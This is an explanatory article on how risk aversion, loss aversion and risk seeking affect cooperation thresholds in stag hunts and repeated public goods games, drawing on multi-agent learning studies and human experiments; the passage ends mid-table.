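A risk-neutral agent therefore needs to be 50% sure that its partner will hunt stag, an agent with β = 0.5 needs to be 71% sure, and an agent with β = 2 only 25% sure. If the partner hunts stag 60% of the time, hunting stag earns an average of 2.4 coins, so the risk-neutral agent does it. The agent with β = 0.5 values that gamble at 1.2 and the sure hare at 1.41, so it hunts hare.

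The direction is the same for any curve. For a general value function v, the earlier formula for the threshold becomes

q = [v(hare) − v(stranded)] / [v(stag) − v(stranded)].

The threshold is the position of the safe payoff between the worst and best payoffs, measured in value instead of coins. A concave value function moves the safe payoff closer to the best one, which raises the threshold, while a convex function lowers it. Neither changes the pure-strategy equilibria, because an agent that is sure what its partner will do still prefers 4 coins to 2, and 2 coins to none.

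However, risk attitude can change which equilibrium is risk-dominant. With payoffs of 4, 2 and 0, neither equilibrium is risk-dominant for risk-neutral agents, but any risk aversion makes hare risk-dominant and any risk seeking makes stag risk-dominant. If a hare is worth only 1 coin, stag remains risk-dominant until the exponent falls below 0.5.

A low threshold also has a disadvantage. An agent with β = 2 will hunt stag with a partner that joins in only 30% of the time, and so averages 1.2 coins when it could have had 2.

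In larger groups, each hunter needs more confidence in every partner. Suppose a stag takes four hunters, and each of the other three turns up independently with probability q. The threshold for q then satisfies q³ = (1/2)^β, so it is 0.79 for a risk-neutral agent, 0.89 for β = 0.5 and 0.63 for β = 2. The risk-neutral hunter can tolerate each partner staying away about one time in five, and the risk-averse hunter (β = 0.5) only about one time in nine.

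However, curvature matters little when the stakes are small compared with what the agent will have whatever happens. For example, if every payoff in the two-player game rises by 10 coins, the threshold for β = 0.5 falls from 0.71 to 0.52.

Loss aversion works without any curvature. Suppose an agent counts gains and losses from the safe payoff of 2. A shared stag is then a gain of 2, and a stranded hunt is a loss of 2 that weighs λ times as much. The agent is indifferent when 2q = 2λ(1 − q), so

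q = λ / (1 + λ),

or 0.69 with the classic λ of 2.25. Adding Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88 changes nothing, since the gain and the loss are the same size. Their probability weights do make a difference, because they shrink the likely gain and enlarge the unlikely loss.

| Agent | Threshold with payoffs 4, 2 and 0 |
|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.25 |
| β = 1 | 0.50 |
| λ = 2.25 only, counting from 2 coins | 0.69 |
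| β = 0.5 | 0.71 |
| All the 1992 parameters, counting from zero | 0.71 |
| All the 1992 parameters, counting from 2 coins | 0.79 |

An agent built to resemble Tversky and Kahneman's students therefore needs considerably more confidence in its partner to cooperate than a risk-neutral agent does, whether it measures gains and losses from zero or from the safe payoff.

### From thresholds to learning

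The threshold also determines which outcome agents learn. Suppose two identical agents each start with some probability of hunting stag and keep adjusting it in whichever direction raises their own average value. Each agent's adjustment is proportional to its partner's probability minus the threshold. The sum of these two differences therefore keeps moving away from zero, whether it starts positive or negative. As a result, the pair ends up hunting stag whenever the average of their starting probabilities is above the threshold.

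If the starting probabilities are uniformly random, two risk-neutral agents end up hunting stag half the time. The figure is about 17% for two agents with β = 0.5 and 88% for two with β = 2. (These figures ignore the sampling noise that real learners face.)

Liu and Fang (2023), in *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games*, give a more pessimistic formula for risk-neutral learners. In terms of the threshold, the probability of reaching stag is (1 − threshold)², the chance that both agents start above the threshold. This is better read as a lower bound, because it leaves out pairs that start on opposite sides and still end up cooperating. At a threshold of one half, for example, the formula gives one quarter, although stag and hare are then symmetric and must be equally likely.

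The correction hardly matters in the game that Liu and Fang trained agents on, where a shared stag is worth 2, a hare 1 and hunting stag alone −10. Stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts it with a probability above 11/12, or about 0.92. Their formula gives a 0.7% chance of reaching stag, and the calculation above gives 1.4%. Even a pair that reached stag could easily lose it, because hare is the better choice against a partner that fails to hunt stag one time in ten.

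### Risk seeking as a way to find cooperation

Liu and Fang's solution was to make agents risk-seeking early in training and then phase the risk seeking out. Each agent learns the whole distribution of returns from an action, not just the average. When choosing an action, it adds to the average return a bonus that gives extra weight to the best returns. The bonus affects the choice of action but not the rewards the agent learns from. It shrinks as training goes on, so the agent eventually chooses by average return.

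Liu and Fang tested the method in ten-round versions of the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, in which agents could react to the previous round. It was the only method tested that reliably reached full cooperation in both games. Risk seeking alone didn't guarantee success, because another risk-seeking learner, which distorted the returns it sampled instead of adding a bonus, failed in both. Liu and Fang suspect that an explicit bonus makes agents explore cooperation more efficiently, though they didn't isolate that cause.

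Agents trained this way could also be exploited. Liu and Fang paired a trained agent with a partner that always hunted hare. Without a component for predicting the partner's actions, the agent scored −100 over ten rounds, which means it hunted the stag alone every time. With that component, it scored 0.65. The bonus had helped the agents learn to cooperate, but they also needed the prediction component to stop cooperating when their partner didn't.

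Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put this kind of optimism on a firmer mathematical footing. Researchers had long used tricks such as learning more slowly from bad outcomes than from good ones. Zhang and colleagues show that a risk-seeking objective can do the same job. In the version they tested, the agent maximises

(1/k) × log(average of e^(k × reward)),

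where a larger k puts more weight on high rewards. They prove that this equals the value of a more favourable policy minus a penalty for how far that policy departs from the agents' real one. In other words, the agent assumes that things will go somewhat better than its experience suggests, but not unboundedly better. With payoffs of 4, 2 and 0, the objective gives a threshold of 1/(1 + e^(2k)), which is 0.27 at k = 0.5 and approaches one half as k approaches zero.

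Zhang and colleagues tried this on a small grid where one agent controls the horizontal position and the other the vertical. The best location gives a high reward only if both agents stay still, and there is a 10-point penalty if either moves. Another location is safer but gives a lower reward. Risk-neutral learners mostly settled on the safer location, while the optimistic learners mostly found the best one.

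Their second test gives weaker support. Two agents tilted a table to keep a ball in the middle, and over ten runs the best optimistic setting scored 169.2 on average, against 167.1 for an ordinary learner. That difference is only about half the ordinary learner's standard deviation of 4.1. The optimistic learner was more clearly better in consistency, with a standard deviation of 1.6.

In both tests the agents received identical rewards, so neither could gain at the other's expense. Zhang and colleagues note that this shared reward keeps the agents' optimism aligned. The result therefore applies much more readily to stag hunts than to public goods games, where optimism about the others gives an agent no reason to contribute.

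### Penalising risky returns or damping the updates

Ganguly and colleagues argue that optimistic methods are good at finding cooperation but poor at keeping it. They also prove that making an agent cautious about its returns backfires, even though it seems an obvious way to protect the agent from an unpredictable partner.

The proof starts from a risk measure that averages payoffs under pessimistic probabilities, and approximates it as the average payoff minus k standard deviations. Hare has no standard deviation to subtract. With payoffs of 4, 2 and 0, stag has an average of 4q and a standard deviation of 4√(q(1 − q)), so the new threshold solves

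4q − 4k√(q(1 − q)) = 2.

At k = 0.5 the threshold is 0.72, almost the same as for an agent with β = 0.5. The paper's formula gives only 0.56 because it divides the increase by the payoff spread, which is 4 here. But the spread cancels out when we work through the paper's own substitution. Caution still raises the threshold, as the paper concludes, but by more than the published formula implies.

Ganguly and colleagues propose damping the learning updates instead. Policy-gradient learning compares each reward with a baseline, such as the average of recent rewards. Their algorithm keeps a running estimate p of the partner's probability of hunting stag, and multiplies every update from a stag hunt by

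1 / (1 + k × p(1 − p)).

The damping is strongest when the partner is least predictable. The algorithm does not damp updates from hare hunts, because hunting hare gives the same payoff whatever the partner does. It can also raise k when joint payoffs fall and lower it when they recover. A high k can slow learning, because the number of episodes the agent may need grows exponentially with k.

The paper has a theorem that damping lowers the cooperation threshold. Working through the expected update shows that this depends on the baseline. Take k = 1 and payoffs of 4, 2 and 0:

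| Baseline (average recent reward) | Threshold with damping |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.56 |

If a pair has been hunting stag successfully, the baseline is close to 4, so being stranded is a large disappointment, which damping softens. If the agent has mostly been stranded, the baseline is below 2, and damping weakens the positive surprise of a successful hunt. Damping therefore looks like a way to preserve cooperation that already works, but it could hinder a pair that has yet to start cooperating. The theorem's formula matches this derivation only when the baseline is exactly one unit above the safe payoff.

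The paper's numerical predictions are also too favourable. For a stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, it lists a fall in the threshold from 0.70 to 0.58, but its formula gives a fall only to 0.68.

The risk labels in the main experiments don't match the theory. In the theory, a positive risk parameter means risk aversion, and a positive parameter in the update rule means damping. In the main experiments, the paper calls the damped version "risk-seeking" and the version that amplifies stag updates "risk-averse", so each algorithm's effect on the updates is a safer guide than its name.

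| Algorithm | Stag updates | Behaviour in the repeated stag hunt | Stag rate with extra noise in the partner's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter of 1 | Damped | Stable stag hunting | Above 92% |
| Plain PPO | Unchanged | Unstable mixture, about 63% stag | About 75% |
| Parameter of −1 | Amplified | Hare | About 10% |

The risk-neutral baseline was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm. Training lasted 3,000 episodes, and adding random noise to the rewards made little difference to the ranking.

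These differences are large given how little the intervention changes each update. At a parameter of 1, damping cuts an update by at most a fifth, and at −1 the algorithm enlarges one by at most a third.

Another problem is that the partner didn't learn. It drew a new random strategy at every step, and if the draw favored neither action, the partner hunted stag half the time on average. Hare would then have been the better choice in the game with a threshold of 0.70. An agent that hunts stag more than 92% of the time with such a partner is persistent, but a designer might not want that persistence. The experiment also leaves out the situation that motivated the theory, in which two agents unsettle each other by learning at the same time.

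An additional experiment, which again uses positive parameters for risk aversion, fits the proof about returns better. When 40% of the partner's behaviour was noise, the risk-averse agents' final rate of cooperation fell to about 50%, while those of the risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents stayed above 90%.

### Cautious agents and unreliable partners

Gonzales and colleagues tested how trained agents fare with a partner that misbehaves, and found a case for caution. In their experiment, two agents collected resources on a 9 × 9 grid and then met to play a stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 2 and 0. Less risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and earned team returns near 60, while more risk-averse agents settled on hare and earned about 20.

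The meaning of this paper's risk parameter also reverses between the formula and the experiments. In the formula, a larger value means more aversion, and in the limit at infinity an agent considers only the worst case. In the experiments, the paper describes agents with low values as the more averse. Perhaps the code used the inverse of the parameter in the formula. The agents' behaviour supports the experimental labels, because the formula gives risk-averse agents a threshold above one half, and the agents with low values were the ones that hunted hare.

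Gonzales and colleagues then replaced some of the partner's actions with a fixed action, such as always moving in one direction. The hare hunters kept most of their returns no matter how often this happened, but the stag hunters' returns fell sharply.

The comparison makes caution look better than it is, because each agent's score is a fraction of what that agent earned with an undisturbed partner. A pair of stag hunters whose returns drop from 60 to 30 keeps only half of them, while a pair of hare hunters that stays at 20 keeps everything, but the stag hunters still earn more. They would have to lose two thirds of their returns to fall to the hare hunters' level. In the one-shot game, too, if a partner switches to hare on 30% of hunts, a stag hunter's average falls from 4 coins to 2.8, which is still more than the hare hunter's steady 2.

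The hare hunters' behaviour and returns are stable, and hunting hare together is an equilibrium. But they do not cooperate, so they fail Ganguly and colleagues' definition of stability, which requires the probability of cooperating to stay above the threshold. Risk aversion in a stag hunt makes an agent's play more predictable by making cooperation rarer, and this counts as a success under a measure based only on retained returns.

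Similar caution applies to proofs that learning converges. Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, use risk aversion to guarantee that learning with several agents converges. Convergence is useful, but it doesn't ensure cooperation, because two agents in a stag hunt can converge on hunting hare.

Gonzales and colleagues' other environment gives better evidence that risk aversion can help agents work together. In Overcooked, a video game adapted for research, two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a cramped, shared kitchen. With the partners they had trained with, moderately risk-averse agents earned about as much as the others. When the partner's actions were wrong 30% of the time, they kept 60–80% of their returns and so earned more than risk-neutral agents and agents that computed Nash equilibria, which kept less than 40%.

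The moderately averse agents also earned two to three times as much as Nash-based partners they had never met. This result is harder to interpret, because an agent can earn more than its partner without helping the team do better. Deliveries earned a team reward, so the gap may largely reflect the extra rewards for intermediate steps such as loading the pot.

The two environments may give different results because Overcooked has no equivalent of the hare. An agent trying to depend less on its partner can't opt out for a guaranteed payoff, so it has to find a way of making soup that tolerates mistakes. In the stag hunt, the easiest way to avoid depending on a partner is to stop cooperating.

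### Risk attitudes that change with success

A fixed exponent makes an agent equally cautious after a success and after a failure. In *Risk Preference and Sequential Choice in Evolutionary Games*, Roos simulated a strategy that depends on the previous outcome. In each generation, agents play two stag hunts with random partners, for payoffs of 8, 4 and 0. Some always hunt stag and some always hunt hare. A third type hunts stag first, then switches to hare if that succeeds or tries stag again if it fails. Roos compares this third type's behavior to prospect theory, in which people avoid risk when they are ahead and seek it when they are behind.

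In a population split evenly between stag and hare hunters, the conditional type earns 12 half the time, 8 a quarter of the time and nothing a quarter of the time. Its average is 8, the same as a hare hunter's, so it has no advantage if agents reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. If each agent instead compares itself with one random other and copies whichever did better, the conditional type beats a hare hunter 62.5% of the time, counting ties as half. This copying rule ignores the size of a loss, so earning nothing hurts the conditional type no more than earning slightly less than the hare hunter would.

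Roos started populations with 3,000 stag hunters, 3,000 hare hunters and 30 of the conditional type, and ran each reproduction rule 200 times. Every population ended up hunting only stag or only hare. Full cooperation was significantly more common under the copying rule. In a typical cooperative run, the conditional type grew from 30 to over 500, which gave the stag hunters more partners. It then dwindled once stag hunters became common.

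The effect may depend on the starting point. An even split is exactly at the threshold, so a small change in either direction decides the outcome. Without the conditional type, a population with 40% stag hunters would fall to about 35% in the next generation under the copying rule, and a few dozen conditional hunters might not be enough to reverse the decline. Roos and Nau (2010) also found that, in some games with a sequence of choices, agents with changing risk preferences outperform agents that maximise their average payoff.

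### Doubt among altruists

Agents that care about each other can face a stag hunt even when their material payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) analyses players who add a fraction of the other's payoff to their own. In one example, joint cooperation gives each player 1 and joint defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −2. A player who counts the other's payoff at half weight gets 1.5 from joint cooperation and only 1 from exploiting a cooperator. If the other defects, the player gets −1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting. This player should cooperate when the other is at least two-thirds likely to do so.

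In Hashidate's model, players don't know how altruistic the other player is. When a player loses more by being exploited than they gain by exploiting, their willingness to cooperate rises with their confidence that the other will cooperate. In the example, if altruism weights are spread evenly between one third and 1, universal cooperation and universal defection are both equilibria, but cooperation is more robust. If players expect 10% of others to cooperate, about 14% will want to, and if they then expect 14%, still more will. Any initial optimism grows in this way until everyone cooperates.

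Hashidate then adds ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the right probabilities. The player has a best guess about how altruistic others are but doesn't fully trust it, so they give more weight to the possibility that their partners are less altruistic. The less confidence the player has in the guess, the larger this shift. Below a certain level of confidence, cooperation unravels even if the guess was correct and would have supported cooperation had the player trusted it.

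The same approach works in the ordinary stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 2 and 0. If θ is the agent's confidence, measured in coins, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + e^(−2/θ)). An agent whose best guess is that its partner will hunt stag 70% of the time hunts stag only if θ is at least 2.4. The threshold formula is the same as Zhang and colleagues' with the sign reversed. An agent that distrusts its beliefs can be mathematically identical to one that dislikes risk, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from their choices in this game.

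Doubt of this kind doesn't affect altruists in the standard public goods game. In the four-agent example, contributing costs an agent 2 coins and gives 2 coins to each of the other three, whatever they do. An agent that values each coin the others get at least a third as much as one of its own should contribute, however little it trusts them.

Existing experiments do little to test Hashidate's prediction of two equilibria. He cites a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini in which cooperation rose from 23% to 60% as the reward for joint cooperation increased. This fits his model, but two equilibria arise only when the loss from being exploited exceeds the gain from exploiting, and none of the four versions of the game met that condition.

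### People in stag hunts

People's choices in stag hunts depend on how risky the options are. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental stag‐hunt games* (2012) compared three versions of the game that differed in relative riskiness (how widely the payoffs from one action range compared with the other) or in the incentive to choose the best reply. Changing relative riskiness alone sharply changed how often people chose stag, while increasing the incentive alone had no effect.

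Whether a person's general attitude to risk predicts their choices is less clear. In *Risk preferences, responsibility, and self-monitoring in a Stag Hunt* (2017), risk-averse people made the riskier choice less often than risk-loving people across a series of games. But Kos (2012), in *Behavioral Determinants of Play in a Stag-Hunt Coordination Game*, found that none of the commonly used measures of risk attitude explained people's first move in a repeated stag hunt. This was a pilot study, so it may have missed a modest effect, but the result resembles Kocher and colleagues' finding that trust and beliefs explained contributions to public goods while risk preferences didn't. Both the positive and the null results are consistent with the threshold formula, because a cautious person who is confident enough that their partner will cooperate will still hunt stag.

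A public goods game can resemble a stag hunt if people take turns. The first person to contribute risks that the next won't reciprocate, while the second already knows what the first did. *Inequity and risk aversion in sequential public good games* reports that more risk-averse first movers contributed less. Among second movers, those who disliked being better off than others were less likely to free-ride and more likely to reciprocate.

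## Repeated play and the risk of punishment

In the stag hunt, risk aversion works against cooperation because hunting a hare is the safe choice. But in a repeated public goods game where the other agents respond to free-riding, keeping the coins becomes the risky choice, so risk aversion can help sustain cooperation.

### How much patience cooperation needs

In the repeated version of the four-agent game, there is no fixed last round. The agents all play a strategy called *grim trigger*, which means they contribute until one of them keeps its coins, and from then on they all keep theirs. Each agent gives every round δ times as much weight as the round before, where δ is between 0 and 1. This factor can represent the agent's patience or the chance that there will be another round.

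An agent that always contributes gets 8 coins in every round. If it keeps its coins instead, it gets 10 once and 4 in every later round. Let u be a value function that the agent applies to each round's payoff. Contributing is at least as good as keeping when

u(8) / (1 − δ) ≥ u(10) + δ × u(4) / (1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ [u(10) − u(8)] / [u(10) − u(4)].

The others can also punish more mildly, by keeping their coins for one round and then contributing again. The agent then gets 4 coins instead of 8 for only one round, and the condition becomes δ ≥ [u(10) − u(8)] / [u(8) − u(4)].

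| Agent | Minimum δ, permanent punishment | Minimum δ, one round of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 1992 value function, counting from 10 coins | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 1992 value function, counting from 4 coins | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 1992 value function, counting from 8 coins | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Risk aversion lowers the threshold because a concave curve moves the middle payoff closer to the best one. The middle payoff is now the 8 coins from cooperating, whereas in the stag hunt it was the payoff from hunting hare.

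Loss aversion has its largest effect when the agent's reference point is the 8 coins from mutual cooperation. Defecting against a cooperator then gains it 2 coins, while each punished round is a loss of 4 coins, which weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. If the reference point is the 4 coins from mutual defection, none of these payoffs is a loss, and the only remaining effect comes from the slight curvature for gains. An agent that has come to expect the free-rider's 10 coins sees every lower payoff as a loss. The factor of 2.25 then cancels out, and the convex curve for losses makes cooperation harder to sustain than with a risk-neutral agent.

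### Each round's payoff or the whole return

These results depend on applying the value function to each round's payoff separately. At δ = 0.3, contributing throughout is worth 11.43 discounted coins and keeping is worth 11.71. An agent that applies β = 0.5 to each round still contributes, because it values the steady stream of 8s at 4.04 and the uneven stream from keeping at 4.02. The agent knows both streams exactly, so there is no gamble, and the curve represents a dislike of uneven payoffs over time.

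If the designer instead applies the curve to the discounted total, the effect disappears. Any increasing function ranks 11.71 above 11.43, so the threshold is 0.33 for every agent.

The effect reverses if each round is followed by another with probability δ and the agent values the total coins it has collected when the game ends. A contributor ends with 8, 16 or 24 coins after one, two or three rounds, while an agent that keeps its coins from the start ends with 10, 14 or 18. The contributor's total now varies more, because cooperation earns more than keeping only if the game lasts beyond the first round.

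| What the agent applies its value function to | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each round's payoff | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| The discounted total of a certain stream | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The total collected before a random end | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The bottom row compares always contributing with always keeping, evaluated at the first round. The curvature has less effect as players accumulate coins, so these thresholds move back towards 0.33 during the game.

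The top row applies when a designer transforms each reward as it arrives. Algorithms that apply a risk attitude to the distribution of returns, such as Liu and Fang's, are closer to the other two rows, and their behavior depends on whether the return is uncertain.

Experimenters have the same problem when they decide how to pay people. They usually simulate an endless game by stopping it at random, with probability 1 − δ after each round. Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo (2013), in *Payment schemes in infinite-horizon experimental games*, show that paying people for every round reproduces the discounted game only if they are risk-neutral, whereas paying for the last round alone also works for other attitudes to risk. Round t is the last with probability (1 − δ) × δ^(t − 1), so averaging over the possible last rounds weights each round's value as discounting does. *A note on payments in the lab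 for infinite horizon dynamic games* (2022) proves that last-round payment is the only scheme that does this across a broad class of games. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, people have behaved much the same under the two schemes, so the choice of scheme may matter less for them than for an agent that follows its formula exactly.

Armas, Merbis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk aversion can promote cooperation*, model a different kind of caution about totals, in which agents try to secure a minimum amount of resources in a limited time, with a given level of confidence. This creates new equilibria in several social dilemmas. For example, suppose our four agents each need 24 coins from exactly three rounds, which they can reach if everyone contributes every time. Payoff-maximisers would keep their coins in the last round and, expecting this of each other, in the earlier rounds too. An agent that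 values only reaching 24 gains nothing from the extra 2 coins it would get by not contributing in the last round, so universal contribution can be an equilibrium.

### When the agent doubts the others

The patience condition assumes that the other three will contribute as long as the agent does. If they might keep their coins from the start, the first contribution is a gamble, as it is in the stag hunt.

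Suppose that with probability q, the other three agents all play grim trigger, and otherwise they all always keep. If they play grim trigger, the agent's average utility per round is G = u(8) − (1 − δ)u(10) − δu(4) higher if it also plays grim trigger than if it always keeps. If they always keep, playing grim trigger gives it L = (1 − δ)[u(4) − u(2)] less per round on average, because it gets 2 coins instead of 4 in the first round. The agent should contribute if q is at least L / (G + L).

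| Agent | Confidence needed at δ = 0.4 | At δ = 0.5 | At δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | Never contributes | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| β = 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 1992 value function, counting from 4 coins | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

Risk aversion helps when the agent values the future only just enough to cooperate. At δ = 0.5 and above, the risk-averse agent needs more confidence than the risk-neutral one, because the risk of contributing alone affects its choice more than the risk of punishment. The loss-averse agent needs more confidence than the risk-neutral one in all three columns, although its minimum δ under certainty was lower. Risk aversion can therefore make established cooperation more secure but harder to start.

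### Random punishment

Uncertain punishment makes free-riding a true gamble. If the other three agents contribute, and an agent that keeps its coins is fined 6 coins with probability p, then contributing gives a sure 8 coins, while keeping gives 10, or 4 if the agent is fined. The fine deters the agent when p is at least [u(10) − u(8)] / [u(10) − u(4)], which is the grim-trigger formula with p in place of δ. A 29% chance of a fine is enough to deter an agent with β = 0.5, compared with 33% for a risk-neutral agent and 43% for one with β = 2.

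Probability weighting can make rare punishment much more effective. An agent with all of Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters and a reference point of 8 coins overweights a small chance of the fine and weighs the loss more than twice as heavily as an equal gain, so a chance of about 10% deters it.

Yu, Sheng and Wang (2026), in *Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference*, study random punishment in a population whose members copy one another. Each member plays a *donation game* with its neighbours on a network, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give a benefit b and a defector does neither. With probability p, a defector loses part of its payoff, and this part grows with the share of its neighbours who cooperate. Cooperators may pay an extra cost to make punishment possible.

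After each round, a randomly chosen member copies one neighbour's strategy, and is more likely to copy a neighbour that seems to be doing well. When judging a defecting neighbour, a risk-averse member overweights the chance of punishment and a risk-seeking member underweights it. When p is one half, the most risk-averse members treat punishment as certain and the most risk-seeking members ignore it.

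Yu and colleagues count cooperation as favoured if a single cooperator among defectors has a better chance of taking over the population than by luck alone. They derive the smallest ratio of b to c that achieves this when payoffs influence copying only weakly. If everyone is connected to everyone else, only the population's average risk preference matters. The table applies their formulas to 100 members, with p = 0.5, no extra cost to punishers, and a maximum penalty of half the defector's payoff. In the star network, one hub is linked to 99 others, who have no other links.

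| Risk preference (population average, or hub in the star) | Everyone connected | Star |
|---|---|---|
| Most risk-averse | 13 | 6 |
| Neutral | 30 | 12 |
| Halfway to most risk-seeking | 88 | 24 |

No benefit is large enough to favour cooperation in either network without punishment. Yu and colleagues find that, when there is punishment, risk aversion lowers the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for cooperation, though in the fully connected population the benefit must still be many times the cost.

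In the star, only the hub's risk preference affects the outcome. The outer members each have one neighbour, so they copy the hub regardless of their own risk preferences, while the hub chooses among 99 strategies. Well-connected members' risk preferences also matter more in networks where the number of links varies less. Yu and colleagues varied the risk preferences of members in six random networks while keeping the average neutral. Making the well-connected members more risk-averse lowered the required ratio, and making them more risk-seeking raised it. Among members with the same number of links, those on fewer of the network's shortest paths had more influence.

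The direction of this result follows closely from the set-up. Only defectors have uncertain payoffs, so overweighting the bad outcome can only make defection look worse. If cooperators also faced random losses, risk aversion would count against them too. No member of the population considers what it would earn by cooperating, so the results apply more directly to agents that copy successful neighbours than to agents that learn from their own rewards. Yu and colleagues also leave multi-player games, such as the public goods game, to future work.

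### Learning agents that value the future

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse agents that learn from their own rewards. They prove that a set of strategies is stable under two standard kinds of reinforcement learning if each prescribed action gives its agent a strictly higher discounted return than the alternatives. "Stable" here means that learners return to the strategies after a small disturbance in their estimates or policies.

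In a repeated donation game between two learners, grim trigger meets this condition when δ is above c/b. *Win-stay, lose-shift*, which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the previous round and defects otherwise, meets it when δ is above c/(b − c). These are the formulas for permanent and one-round punishment, respectively, for a risk-neutral agent. With b = 5 and c = 1, the thresholds are 0.20 and 0.25.

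Grim trigger, the harsher strategy, has the lower threshold, but Geng and colleagues show that it becomes unstable when agents are very patient and explore rarely. One exploratory defection starts the punishment, which ends only if both agents cooperate in the same round. A rough calculation suggests that a patient agent therefore has a reason to abandon the punishment and keep cooperating, in the hope that its partner will explore at the same moment. Win-stay, lose-shift restores cooperation within two rounds. In simulations with δ = 0.999, agents that started out always defecting reliably learned this strategy.

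Always defecting is also stable, and the learners left it only because their samples were noisy. Geng and colleagues tested this in a stag hunt, where agents that started out choosing hare switched to stag sooner if they updated on smaller, noisier batches of experience. Without noise, these learners might never have reached cooperation, although Ganguly and colleagues found that noise can also push agents out of it.

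Geng and colleagues also analyse a public goods game in which free-riding can lower the multiplier in later rounds. The multiplier is high in a good state and low in a bad one. After a round in the good state, the chance of moving to the bad state equals the fraction of agents who kept their coins. The game returns to the good state only after everyone contributes. With multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2, universal contribution among four agents is stable if δ is above 0.75. With five agents, it is not stable at any δ, because each agent has less influence on the state.

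The proof assumes risk-neutral agents, but it also covers curved values, because applying a curve to each round's payoff just gives the agent a different reward. With 4 coins each, an agent that is the only one to keep its coins in the good state gets 12.4 coins instead of 11.2, but faces a one-in-four chance that the next round pays 4.8 instead of 11.2. An agent with β = 0.5 chooses not to keep its coins if δ is above 0.60. An agent with β = 2 keeps them however patient it is, because it values the extra 1.2 coins now more than a quarter of the later loss.

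### What people do in repeated games

The patience formula predicts that risk-averse people will cooperate more. Snijders and Raub (1998), in *Revolution and Risk*, derived this for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found support for it in an experiment. They also predicted that people who are risk-averse for gains and risk-seeking for losses would cooperate more readily when the payoffs are gains. This corresponds to the table above, where the threshold is 0.30 when the agent counts from 4 coins and 0.38 when it counts from 10. After controlling for risk preferences, they found no such difference between gains and losses. In a related experiment, only a minority of people had the pattern of preferences this prediction assumes.

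*The effect of nonlinear utility on behaviour in repeated prisoner's dilemmas* (2010) measured people's value functions and had them play several repeated games. Risk aversion promoted cooperation, and loss aversion possibly did too, but there was no evidence that a concave value function did. This fits poorly with the formula, in which risk attitudes affect cooperation through the curvature of the value function. People's risk aversion may have come from something else, such as the way they treat probabilities.

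Sabater-Grande and Georgantzis (2002), in *Accounting for risk aversion in repeated prisoners’ dilemma games*, found instead that more risk-averse players cooperated less. They also compared a random ending with payoffs that shrank at an equivalent, known rate. The most risk-averse players defected more often when the ending was random. An agent that values its total earnings would do the same, since for β = 0.5 the threshold is 0.40 with a random ending and 0.33 with shrinking payoffs. Doubt about partners could also explain why risk-averse players cooperated less overall.

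Later experiments by Dreber, Proto, Davis and their respective colleagues found no robust relationship in either direction. One would expect a mix of positive, negative and null results if people fear both punishment and exploitation, and the balance between these fears varies from game to game.

Two experiments with students in Bonn support this explanation. In the first, 96 students played 20 rounds with the same partner, under payoffs that favoured cooperation. They cooperated about 70% of the time, and the more risk-averse students cooperated somewhat more (a correlation of 0.21). In the second, 73 students played either a game that strongly favoured cooperation or one that barely rewarded it. The correlation was 0.41 in the former and close to zero in the latter. In the games that favoured cooperation, risk aversion predicted cooperation only when students expected their partner to cooperate,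 which is when punishment is the main thing to fear. The students knew how many rounds they would play, so the formula for an endless game doesn't strictly apply, but the fear of retaliation works similarly until the last few rounds.

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed doubt about the partner by telling 100 students that they were playing against a computer program that used grim trigger. Students earned 75 points for mutual cooperation, 120 for defecting on a cooperator and 30 for mutual defection, so a risk-neutral player should cooperate if the chance of another round is above 0.5. The students cooperated in 9.5% of first rounds when that chance was 0.1 and in 76% when it was 0.7.

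The students responded strongly to the chance of another round, but overall they cooperated in 48% of first rounds, compared with 33% under the best policy. Risk aversion can't explain much of this excess. Even if the students valued each round separately, no positive exponent would bring the threshold for cooperation below 0.34, yet some cooperated when the chance of another round was 0.33 or less. Loss aversion with a reference point of 75 points would lower the threshold to 0.31, but this wouldn't explain the cooperation at 0.25 and 0.1. Duffy and colleagues attribute part of the excess to inattention and limits on reasoning.

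The experiment provides little evidence about moderate risk aversion because it used no continuation probabilities between 0.4 and 0.67. A student with β = 0.5 would have a threshold of 0.42 when valuing each round separately and about 0.57 when valuing total earnings. Both thresholds fall in that gap, so this student would make the same first-round choices as a risk-neutral one. In April 2025, the researchers registered a follow-up, *Subject Characteristics and Play of Repeated Games* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2025), which again uses grim-trigger programs and adds a paid measure of each person's risk aversion.

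## Separate values for shared and private payoffs

Contributing can be an agent's best choice even in a single round if the agent values its shared payoff and its private payoff by different rules. Orzan and colleagues built agents like this. Each one maximises

(shared payoff)^β + private payoff,

so the exponent changes what the agent's share of the pool is worth to it, while kept coins count at face value. In the four-agent game, the values of contributing and keeping are then:

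| Others who contribute | β = 0.5: contribute / keep | β = 1 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 |
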